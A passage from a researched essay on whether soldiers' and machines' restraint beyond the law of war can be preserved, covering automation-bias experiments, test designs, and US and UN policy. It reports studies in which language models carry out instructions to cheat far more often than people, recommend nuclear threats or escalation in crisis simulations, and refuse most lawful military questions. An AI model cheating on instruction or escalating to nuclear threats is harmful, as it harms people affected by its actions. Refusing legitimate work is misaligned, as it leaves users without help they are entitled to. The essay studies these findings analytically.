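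Heller's reply is about compliance with the law, and on that subject it is sound. An officer who defers to a machine that never mistakes farmers for fighters will not kill farmers by mistake, but he won't spare any lawful targets either. Heller can accept this because he thinks sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war worse than better. Someone who values mercy has reason to worry about deference even when the machine is right.

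### Experiments with machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this subject, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured.

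In most rounds, participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and they randomly varied whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes people who took good advice and people who listened to a human, so it doesn't measure automation bias. It also understates how easily participants gave way when the advice contradicted them. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted them in half of the rounds, however skilled they were. If they changed their answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 46% of those rounds.

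The participants had good reason to take advice, because they could hardly do the task themselves. On average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have got them 2.5. Their behaviour may therefore reveal little about how an experienced analyst would act.

According to Horowitz and Kahn's summary of the published version, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. People who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Shany and Shereshevsky add that participants trusted a well-trained human more than a well-trained AI, but trusted an AI still in training more than a human still in training.

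In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study, the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely.

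This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to check machines. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be responsible, but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were American volunteers, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The earlier study was available by June 2023, so the cadets had had about two more years to get used to AI. They were also students taking a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake, so the result may not hold for a tired officer in the third week of a war.

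Two other experiments that Shany and Shereshevsky describe involved more experienced people. Christopher Whyte studied elite decision-making in cyber conflict and found that people relied on AI more readily when it assisted human intelligence-gathering than when it was the only basis for a decision. Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action if an AI, rather than human analysts, had analyzed the intelligence.

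The experts' caution could save lives, but it probably came from doubt about the analysis. If so, it would lessen as the machines improved and the experts came to trust them. Lussu's reluctance did not depend on doubt about his target, so better intelligence would not have removed it. To test whether machine advice weakens that kind of restraint, researchers would have to show officers people who are plainly lawful targets, give only half of the officers a machine's recommendation to strike, and count how many in each group decline.

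### Heller on control in real time

Critics of autonomous weapons often ask for human control during an attack. Heller describes this control as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control does, a group that campaigns on these weapons. The group wants a person who is fully aware of the situation in the target area, has enough time to deliberate about the target, and can quickly suspend or abort the attack. Heller doubts that people can do this job.

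One reason is complacency. He cites research that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that warning people to check the machine does not prevent it. A warning can even make them trust the machine too little. Complacency also gets worse as machines get better, because people stop looking for errors they rarely find. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

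Another reason is that supervisors struggle to stay attentive. A supervisor who watches several screens for hours becomes exhausted. If he instead relaxes until the weapon selects a target, he has to switch suddenly from an easy task to a hard one, and people make many mistakes when they do that. Heller expects faster weapons to make this worse. He also thinks nobody will be able to control the targeting of a swarm, a group of small weapons that share information and coordinate their own attacks.

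The West Point results are weak evidence against his pessimism about complacency. The cadets had years of education, which may work better than a warning. But the difference between the cadets and the public does not show that the cadets were free of the bias, and the study did not test them over eight hours of watching a screen.

Heller's point about attention applies mainly to a supervisor with a veto. A weapon that needs approval waits if its supervisor's mind wanders, so a lapse causes a delay rather than a death. Approval would be too slow for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but the man at the stream would still have been within reach of the sergeant's drone a minute later. Undertrust is also less dangerous when a person can only reject targets. The Vincennes crew could fire on their mistaken belief, but an officer who can only reject targets can do no worse than let an enemy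 go, though that may still lead to deaths on his own side.

### Whether the power to refuse is enough

Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that officers may defer heavily to decision-support systems, though they call the assumption questionable. They still think, for two reasons, that their objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to these systems.

Their main reason is that the officer presumably trusts the machine because he thinks it is better than he is at telling whether a target is lawful. He can still choose whether to attack a lawful target, which is the choice they want to protect. He can accept that the man at the stream is a soldier and still let him live, and if he decides to follow the machine, that is also his choice.

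Shany and Shereshevsky also argue that a choice doesn't have to be free from pressure, since the law holds soldiers responsible even for crimes they were pressed to commit. An officer who feels compelled to accept a recommendation can still override it. In their view, the formal ability to choose is what matters, and it disappears only when nobody has a role in the final decision.

Renic and Schwarz think the presence of a person provides false comfort. In their article on Gospel, they write that what matters is "humanity", by which they mean a commitment to decency and restraint and a refusal to define the enemy too broadly. Operators are unlikely to know what data the system uses or how often it is wrong, and under time pressure they tend to favour action over inaction. Drawing on Kelman, whose account of massacres Güneysu also uses, Renic and Schwarz argue that routine leaves people with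 fewer decisions to make, and so fewer occasions on which a moral question might occur to them. Tank's *Elke Schwarz* presents a similar view, that such systems "marginalise human agency" even though they are not autonomous weapons.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) asks whether human judgment is present "in sufficient quantities" when people program a system in advance. In their view, agency comes in degrees, so an officer could have the power to refuse and still exercise too little judgment. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that some decision-support systems reduce a person's approval to "nominal input" without any legal or moral reflection. It also argues that armies use such systems to make controversial weapons look legitimate.

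Shany and Shereshevsky are right that trusting a machine about the law is different from letting it decide whom to spare. But if an officer's screen displays "lawful target" and offers a button marked "approve", he can easily click it without noticing that he still had to decide whether to spare the target.

The formal power to refuse may be enough for Shany and Shereshevsky's argument from dignity, which concerns the ability to choose, but it is not enough for their structural argument. That argument was that lawful machines could raise the harm done in war from the level people inflict to the maximum the law permits. An officer who can refuse but never does would have the same effect. If he approves all hundred lawful targets on his list, a hundred people die, just as they would if an autonomous weapon had found them. The structural argument therefore depends on officers sometimes refusing,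 so Shany and Shereshevsky have a reason to care about the pressures and habits they set aside.

A different difficulty for Renic and Schwarz is that they rely heavily on a campaign by an army that, on their own account, had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting. That makes it hard to tell whether the software weakened its users' restraint or only helped them carry out an already permissive policy. They reply that correcting the policy would not remove the problem, because systems designed for speed and scale will always make restraint difficult. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from an army that uses similar software under strict rules.

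Heller thinks they expect too much of people, whom he regards as the cause of war's barbarity. The drone cases partly support him, because having a person watch the target, and even pity him, was not enough to save anyone.

### Conditions for a real choice

An officer has a real choice only if he can refuse in practice and has some chance to see why he might want to. Both depend on how the army organises his work.

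An officer needs time to consider restraint after he has settled whether the target is lawful. How much he needs depends on the case. Half a minute was enough at the stream, where the facts were clear, but he may need an hour to understand the situation in a house with several people in it. A fixed minimum would be easy to enforce, but it wouldn't ensure that he used the time to think about the strike.

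The officer also needs to see the person. Lussu changed his mind when the Austrian lit a cigarette, and the British Reaper operator began to feel pity when two men walked back to their truck. A confidence score of 94% cannot have that effect. An army could require live video before approving a strike on someone in the open. It often won't have video of someone inside a building, and then the officer can only know what others have recorded about the target, such as whether he is a cook or a commander.

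Seeing each person helps little if there are too many. Research that Heller cites found that complacency is most common when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and anyone who approves a hundred strikes in a day will probably start to treat them alike. More staff could solve much of this. If an army considers a thousand targets a day and wants an officer to spend ten minutes on each, it needs about 167 hours of work, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. An army could spare 21 officers even in a fast campaign. The delay would matter more, because some targets will have moved after ten minutes, and the army would have to accept losing them.

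Finally, the officer must be able to decline without being punished, formally or informally. An officer who has to write a page to justify each refusal, but nothing to justify an approval, will refuse less often. So will one whose superiors rank him by the number of strikes he approves. An army could let him decline without giving a reason, or let him pass the target to a colleague, as Graves did when he handed his rifle to the sergeant. That would protect the officer's conscience, but the target might still be killed, as the man in the bath was after Graves declined to shoot him.

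No army is likely to drop all penalties for declining to strike when its own troops are under fire, and an operator who let a patrol die because he felt sorry for its attackers would be hard to defend. A commander could let operators decline only when the target poses no immediate danger, which is also when Renic thinks mercy can be admirable. The sergeant could then have let the water carrier go without fear of a court martial, but she might still have had to face the soldiers he shot at that afternoon.

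## Whether a machine or a test can reproduce human restraint

Giving officers time, live video and the freedom to decline is expensive, so an army might prefer a machine that sometimes holds fire by itself. Before buying one, it would need a test that distinguishes a restrained machine from one that attacks everybody the law allows, which a count of unlawful strikes cannot do.

### A thousand possible strikes

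In a hypothetical comparison, human crews and an autonomous weapon face the same 1,000 possible strikes. The person in view is a lawful target in 900 cases and someone the law protects, such as a farmer or a surrendering soldier, in the other 100.

| | Human crews | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people struck | 5 | 2 |
| Lawful targets struck | 828 | 900 |
| Lawful targets spared | 72 | 0 |
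| All strikes | 833 | 902 |

The machine passes any test that asks only whether it makes fewer unlawful strikes than people do. It also makes 69 more strikes altogether.

Choosing the crews means accepting three more unlawful strikes in exchange for 72 sparings. That makes sense only if 24 sparings are worth more than avoiding one unlawful strike. Someone who would let 30 enemy soldiers die to save one farmer should therefore choose the machine, and someone who would let no more than 20 die should choose the crews.

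The crews in this example spare 8% of lawful targets, and no one has shown that real soldiers spare that many. If the crews spared one in twenty, sparing each person would have to be worth more than 1/15 as much as preventing an unlawful strike. If they spared one in a thousand, they would let about one man go, and sparing him would have to be worth more than preventing three unlawful strikes, which hardly anyone would accept.

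Heller's worry that spared enemies kill later affects the choice between crews and the machine more than the legal record does. Suppose each spared fighter goes on to kill 0.2 people, the average in the earlier example of two armies, and each of those deaths is as bad as an unlawful strike. For the crews to be the better choice, sparing a fighter must then be worth more than 1/24 plus 0.2, or about a quarter, of an unlawful strike. At 0.7 deaths per fighter, the figure that included civilians, it must be worth about three quarters. If each strike kills one person, people who count every life equally would still choose the crews in both cases. They would switch to the machine only if each spared fighter killed more than about 0.96 people.

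Chance can also make test results misleading. Two systems with the same true error rate of 3.5%, each shown 100 protected people, would differ by three or more unlawful strikes about a third of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 5% and 2%, testers would need to show each system about 600 protected people.

### What a wider test could count

The simplest addition is a count of everyone who dies. It would include anyone killed in the 69 extra strikes, but a machine that never fired would get a perfect score, so testers would have to give crews and machines the same mission. They might have each defend the same stretch of front for a month and compare how many people die on both sides. The total would then also include some of the people killed by fighters who had been spared.

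Counting captures is attractive because a prisoner is alive and out of the war, which largely answers Heller. But a drone can rarely take a prisoner unless its own troops are close by or the enemy soldier is willing to walk to them, as Ruslan Anitin was. Testers would therefore have to divide captures by the number of realistic chances to make one.

The most direct measure of restraint beyond the law is the number of lawful strikes withheld. To count them, an army would need a record of each person whom the system recognised as a lawful target and could have hit but did not attack. The record must show recognition because a machine that fails to notice an enemy soldier also leaves him alive, but not through restraint. Human crews would have to keep the same record for comparison, and they might not want to write down that they let an enemy go.

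Some researchers already measure more than breaches of the law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which language models chose actions for rival states over 14 turns. He counted strikes on purely civilian targets, which the law forbids, and on dual-use targets, which have both civilian and military uses and which the law may permit. He also assigned each strike an estimated civilian death toll.

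Llama-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its runs, compared with 16.7% for Gemini-2.5. The two models made similar numbers of strikes on dual-use targets, at 17.4 per run for Llama and 14.8 for Gemini. A test that counted only unlawful strikes would show a large difference between the models, but not how similarly they acted where the law leaves a choice. Estimated deaths per strike also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

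Drinkall warns that half of the 30 available actions involved physical force, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and he had no human players for comparison. His measures also leave out enemy soldiers, so they would not cover the water carrier.

In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) would instead ask whether a weapon can spare people who have a moral right not to be harmed. The law lets soldiers kill people who have done nothing to lose their moral right to life, such as conscripts whose government deceived them. She thinks the law is right to allow this, because soldiers act under duress and with poor information, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend themselves. But she argues that a robot should not have the same permission, because it has no life to defend and cannot be blameless or guilty.

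Human restraint beyond the law of war is a good reason not to treat the law as a sufficient standard for machines, but it is much harder to turn into a test. A robot may feel no fear, but its makers cannot tell a deceived conscript from a willing one on a video feed any better than a soldier can. A government that believes in its cause will also disagree with its enemy about who has lost the right to life.

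### A quota of sparings

An army that admired its crews' record could require the machine to spare 8% of lawful targets. The machine would then spare 72 fighters, as the crews did, and strike two protected people instead of five, so its record would look better than theirs. But the machine could most easily meet the quota by sparing the people the army least wants to hit, or those who are hardest to hit, so it might kill the water carrier and let a mortar crew go.

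The crews spared 8% because of what they happened to see, not because they were aiming for that figure. On a quiet front where men were washing and smoking, they might have spared 200, and during an assault on their own trench they might have spared nobody. A machine with a quota would still let 8% of the attackers through during such an assault.

Mercy depends on something about the person spared, so testers could check whether a system's decisions depend on it too. They could show the system the same soldier twice, once with a can of water in each hand and once setting up a machine gun, and see whether its decision changes. They could then alter details that should not matter, such as the colour of his hair, and see whether the decision stays the same. A system that spared people by quota would fail this test even if it spared the right number.

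### Confidence thresholds

Doubt is the easiest of the three motives for restraint to build into a machine. Software can estimate the probability that a person is a lawful target, and engineers can prevent the machine from firing when that probability is below a chosen threshold. The right threshold depends on how they weigh killing a protected person against letting a lawful target go. If the first mistake is *c* times as bad as the second, the machine should fire only when the probability is above *c*/(*c* + 1), which is 90% if *c* is 9 and 99% if *c* is 99.

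An army could set this level well above what the law requires. The machine would apply it as strictly in the tenth hour as in the first, and could often keep watching until it was more certain. But its estimates would have to be accurate, so that about 99 in 100 of the people it rates as 99% likely to be lawful targets are lawful targets. Software that meets this standard on a test range may not meet it in a new town. A sergeant may feel uneasy about a scene because it is unfamiliar, whereas software can misjudge such a scene and still report a high probability.

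A certainty threshold would not help the water carrier, because a better camera would increase the machine's certainty that he is a lawful target. The threshold makes the machine hold fire when its certainty is low, so it spares fewer lawful targets as certainty rises.

### Coded rules and the ethical governor

Engineers can also write restraint into a machine as rules. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" in Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. Eggert quotes the book for Arkin's demand that autonomous weapons obey the same laws as people.

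The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and checks each proposal against two sets of rules. The first contains prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and breaking any one of them blocks the attack. The second contains obligations from the mission, and at least one of them must call for the attack. If the proposal passes, the software looks for a weapon and a way of firing that keep civilian harm within limits, and it holds fire if it finds none.

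Arkin's robot therefore needs both legal permission and an order that covers the target before it can fire. A commander could protect the water carrier by leaving lone soldiers out of the orders. But if the orders do cover him, the robot must attack, and the design doesn't give it the sergeant's freedom to let him go anyway.

One of Arkin's scenarios comes from Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone had about 190 suspected Taliban fighters in view at a funeral. The military held back, reportedly because its rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. A governor could reproduce this restraint because it was already a rule, but the rule would not stop it from attacking the same men once they had left the cemetery.

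A commander can use coded rules to show mercy to a kind of person he thought of in advance, but the rules cannot reproduce a soldier's intuition. A soldier who acts on intuition cannot say which rule an attack would break, so engineers have no stated rule to code.

### People and language models under instruction

Language models might come closer to mercy and intuition, because nobody writes out their decisions as rules. They learn from large amounts of human writing, and their makers then train them to decline some requests. If a commander told such a model to attack, it might refuse and explain why.

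*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how often people and models carry out instructions to cheat. In one experiment, 390 Americans wrote instructions telling an agent how to report ten die rolls for them. They would earn from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six, so they could make more money by lying. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to the model GPT-4, and later repeated the test with three more models. The human agents earned a small bonus for reporting what the writer wanted.

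In a second experiment, on taxes, the writers earned money by sorting numbers and then told an agent how much of it to declare, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross.

People carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 95% in the die-roll experiment and about 60% in the tax experiment. Three of the four models still mostly cheated when the die-roll task included a general reminder about fairness. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. This ban resembles one of Arkin's prohibitions, since somebody had to foresee the wrong and forbid it.

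Köbis and colleagues also studied the people who give instructions. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about half when they chose examples for it to learn from, and only about 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. If commanders are at all similar, one who would never order his crews to shoot everybody in sight might still turn a dial towards "maximum enemy losses", and some restraint would then be lost before the machine had decided anything.

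Die rolls and taxes are nevertheless weak evidence about killing. The money at stake was a few cents, and the people were online volunteers under no military discipline. Most people obeyed in Milgram's experiments, where a man in charge stood by and insisted. Model makers have also worked much harder to stop models from helping with violence than to stop them from cheating at dice. Above all, the agents who refused were refusing to do something wrong, like a soldier who disobeys an unlawful order. Their refusals are weak evidence about a soldier who spares a man he is allowed to kill.

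### Refusal and escalation in military tests

Models often refuse military requests that are plainly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help breaking the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%.

Language models also refuse many lawful requests. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. DeepSeek R1 refused about 26% of them, GPT-5.2 refused 95%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98%. The veterans chose questions likely to prompt refusals, so these rates do not describe ordinary military use. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues work for a company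 that builds military language models, and they think a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. They also showed that a developer can remove many of a model's refusals, so those refusals last only as long as whoever controls the model wants to keep them.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military rules, found few outright refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B, for example, refused nine questions, or 1.7%. The refusals tended to cluster around questions such as when troops may open fire and how they should treat detainees. They don't show that a model can be merciful, because refusing to explain a rule spares no one. It may even leave a soldier less sure whom he must not shoot.

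The same model can be very cautious in one test and very willing in another. GPT-5.2 refused nearly all the veterans' questions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, for advice in nuclear crises and collected more than 47,000 responses from each. GLM-4.7 failed to answer most often, with five refusals and about 200 invalid answers, so GPT-5.2 must have given a usable answer more than 99% of the time, even when the question was whether to use nuclear weapons. The veterans asked open questions, while the nuclear prompts offered a short list of options. Refusal seems to depend much more on the wording and form of a question than on how many people could die.

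In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Jensen and colleagues gave each model each prompt five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Their settings allowed for some randomness, but if a model recommends restraint in one answer and a nuclear threat in another on the same facts, those facts are not the reason for its restraint.

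In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew, even under acute pressure. The simulations had no human players, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models handling a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. However, backing down as a head of state is a political decision, which is very different from letting one man go back to his trench.

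The closest test of whether models refuse for good reasons had nothing to do with war. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model versions for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but still tended to refuse. A soldier who shows mercy, by contrast, sees a reason to depart from what everyone expects of him and acts on it.

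None of these experiments gave a model authority to strike a man who was plainly a lawful target in a scene with a detail that might move a person to spare him. Researchers could run such a test with the paired scenes described above and give the same scenes to serving officers. They would need to repeat each scene many times, as Jensen and colleagues did, to separate restraint from chance. They would also need to test current models, because developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies.

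### Copying what soldiers do

Another approach is to train a machine on the decisions of an army's own crews. This suits intuitive decisions well, because the crews would not have to explain why they held fire, as long as the software could record that they did.

A machine trained to copy human decisions can easily lose rare behaviour. The crews in the invented example fired at 92% of lawful targets, so a machine that fired at all of them would match the crews' decisions 92% of the time. If engineers trained it to do whatever a crew would most probably do, it might never spare anyone, and a tester who looked only at its accuracy could be satisfied. To preserve the crews' restraint, the engineers would have to tell it to hold fire even when a crew would only sometimes have done so. Someone would have to decide how often a crew must hold fire before the machine does too, which is partly a decision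 about how merciful the machine should be.

A machine that copies people also copies their faults. Shany and Shereshevsky warn that a machine that imitated soldiers might learn the excessive force they use out of fear, revenge or hatred, as well as their restraint. A machine that copied the crews perfectly would strike five protected people, as the crews do.

Engineers could avoid much of this by allowing the copy only to reject targets that a lawful machine proposed, as an army might limit a cruel operator. If both programs worked perfectly, the pair would strike at most two protected people, no more than the machine alone, and would spare the same 72 fighters as the crews. That is a better result than either the machine or the crews could achieve alone.

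Software that copies human restraint might have learned to spare people who look like its own side. Every weapon that used it would then have the same bias, whereas the prejudices of many different crews might partly cancel out. But testers could change a man's face in a thousand scenes and measure the effect on the software's decisions, which would be hard to do with a soldier. Engineers could then correct the software before anyone used it.

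### Whether programmed restraint is predetermined

Even if engineers built this pair of programs, Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that their mercy was still predetermined. The strength of this objection depends on what "predetermined" means.

Somebody might have decided in advance whether a machine would strike a person carrying water. That is true of a coded rule, since an engineer who exempts people carrying water has already decided to spare them. It is much less true of software that learns from examples, because its makers often cannot predict what it will do in a situation they never imagined.

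It might instead mean that the machine's program and camera input determine its decision, so it could not have decided otherwise. Many philosophers believe that earlier causes determine human decisions in much the same way. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid that dispute by citing Saul Smilansky, who argues that belief in free will is essential whether or not free will exists. But a man who knew that enemy drones sometimes spared people, for reasons he couldn't list, could also believe that his fate was not yet decided.

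Cummings proposes certifying machines before battle, which requires them to behave predictably. Predictable behavior can still include mercy, since we can predict much of what good people will do. If Lussu had spared every unsuspecting man he ever aimed at, his friends could have predicted each case, and we would probably admire him more. A machine's restraint is just as valuable when testers can predict it, provided it responds to the right things.

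The objection is stronger if it is about who decides. Walzer's soldiers saw that the enemy had a life like their own. As far as anyone knows, a drone has no life to compare with the water carrier's. It might spare him because of the cans in his hands, but not because he is someone like itself. Better software would not remove this difference, and no test of the drone's behaviour could detect it. The difference would also remain if nobody could predict what the drone would do, so it has little to do with predetermination.

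## Who should hold the discretion not to strike

The man at the stream survived because a sergeant turned her drone away, but other people could have saved him before she saw him. Her commander could have ordered the unit not to attack lone soldiers outside their trenches. Her government could have made that a standing rule for all its forces. The company that wrote the drone's software could have refused to let the army use it against people. None of them would have known about the two cans of water, but each could have protected many more men than she did.

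A sergeant's mercy also depends on who happens to be on duty. If the next sergeant on the shift would have fired, the man's life depended on when he went for water. An order would have removed that element of luck and left a written record that others could question.

### A commander's order in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan in June 2009, after air strikes had killed many civilians. On 6 July NATO published parts of his new tactical directive. The directive allowed air strikes and artillery fire on homes only under very limited conditions, which NATO kept secret. Troops could still defend themselves if they had no other option. McChrystal acknowledged that holding fire could endanger his soldiers, but thought alienating the population would endanger them far more.

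The directive was stricter than the law's limit on excessive civilian harm, because troops sometimes had to let fighters escape from a house they could lawfully have bombed. The fighters' escape was a side effect, since McChrystal wanted to protect civilians and win the war. The directive would not have helped a lone soldier in the open, like the water carrier.

The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from their air strikes fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010, although the foreign force was growing quickly. Total civilian deaths rose in both years because insurgents killed more people. The directive probably caused part of the fall in deaths from air strikes, but McChrystal applied it to the whole force at once, so no units remained under the old rules for comparison.

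Foreign military deaths in Afghanistan rose from 521 in 2009 to 711 in 2010, according to the website iCasualties. But the NATO-led force grew faster, from about 84,000 in December 2009 to about 131,000 a year later, and roadside bombs caused more than half of the combat deaths. These totals can't show how many soldiers died because someone refused them an air strike.

Restraint may also have saved some soldiers. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro, 2010) found that attacks in an Afghan district increased after international forces harmed civilians there. It estimated that avoiding one typical incident, with two civilian casualties, would prevent about six violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Even if that is right, the soldiers who benefited may not have been the ones under fire when a commander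 turned down their request for a strike.

Those soldiers complained bitterly. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops near the village of Ganjgal. Officers at a command post turned down repeated calls for artillery, and five Americans died as a result of the battle. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with the advisers, wrote that the officers had cited the new rules. An Army investigation blamed poor leadership at the command post.

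Michael Hastings described another case in *The Runaway General* (2010), his Rolling Stone profile of McChrystal. Officers near Kandahar had repeatedly asked to tear down a house the Taliban used as a fighting position. Their superiors refused because of the new restrictions, and a young corporal was later killed there. One of his sergeants said the houses in the area were abandoned. If so, the refusal spared no one, and a soldier standing outside could have seen that.

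Hastings also saw instructions telling soldiers to patrol only where they were reasonably certain they would not need lethal force. He concluded that officers had distorted McChrystal's rules as they passed them down the chain of command. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, barred subordinate commanders from tightening the directive without his approval.

Other officers showed too little restraint. Two months after the directive, a German colonel ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, where a crowd had gathered around them. The European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) that the pilots asked more than once whether they should first fly low to scatter the people. The colonel, who had the authority to order this warning, said no. Germany later made payments to the families of 91 dead.

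NATO officers called the conduct they wanted "courageous restraint", and in 2010 they considered a medal for it but never created one. McChrystal had written that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation and that he expected his troops to act on his intent. His directive therefore still relied on soldiers' good judgment, but it gave them a general's support if they held fire, which the sergeant at the stream did not have.

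### Looser rules since 2025

Pete Hegseth, who became US defence secretary in January 2025, has long opposed restrictive rules of engagement. In his book *The War on Warriors* (2024), he recalls a military lawyer telling his platoon in Iraq not to shoot a man with a rocket launcher until he aimed it at them. Hegseth told his men to ignore the advice.

In February 2025 he dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. CBS News reported the same month that he had eased limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones and widened the range of people American forces could target. That September he told several hundred generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He promised "maximum lethality" and more authority for the people doing the fighting.

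Looser rules don't oblige anyone to fire. The sergeant could still spare the water carrier, and with fewer orders to follow, she would decide more for herself. But superiors who have asked for maximum lethality would be harder to convince that she was right to spare an enemy. Men whom a stricter order would have protected now depend entirely on whoever is watching them. A government can also remove the protection of stricter orders quickly, as Hegseth's first eight months in office showed.

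### Human judgment in US policy

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the US Department of Defense kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023, and that the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN.

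The phrase "judgment over the use of force" covers more than whether force is lawful, so it leaves room for mercy. But it does not entitle anyone to decline a lawful strike. A commander who chose a stretch of front and a type of target, and then activated a weapon, might have exercised an appropriate level of judgment even if no one looked at the water carrier.

In a summary of the directive, the US Department of Defense says that people who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The rules of engagement are the most likely of these to protect a lawful target, and Hegseth wants to loosen them. Even Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticised the Department for leaving ambiguities in the directive, valued human judgment as essential for complying with the law of war and did not mention mercy in the same passage.

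The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover software that only ranks targets for an officer. Yet judging by the record of Lavender and Maven, such software may leave the officer little time to think about sparing anyone.

### The draft international rules

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts has been working on a draft, which its chair has revised several times. A version he circulated in May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and tied it to compliance with international law, particularly the law of war. Its proposed measures included limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on where and how long it may operate.

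A commander could meet those limits when activating a weapon by restricting it to enemy soldiers on one stretch of front between dawn and noon. The weapon could still attack every soldier who went for water. Like the American directive, the draft governs the lawful use of a weapon but does not protect a person who wants to decline a strike that the law allows.

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. Before the meeting, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that the text under discussion could form the basis of a future instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the parties instead agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether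 it should be binding.

Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions under the Convention require consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked a mandate for a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

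The ICRC regretted the result. It wants a treaty that would, among other things, prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. Such a ban would protect the water carrier far better than the May 2025 wording, because a person would have to decide on any attack against him. The ban would not settle whether that person could refuse without punishment.

### A company's limits on use

In 2026 Anthropic, a private American company that makes the AI language model Claude, tried to hold part of this discretion. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

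The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

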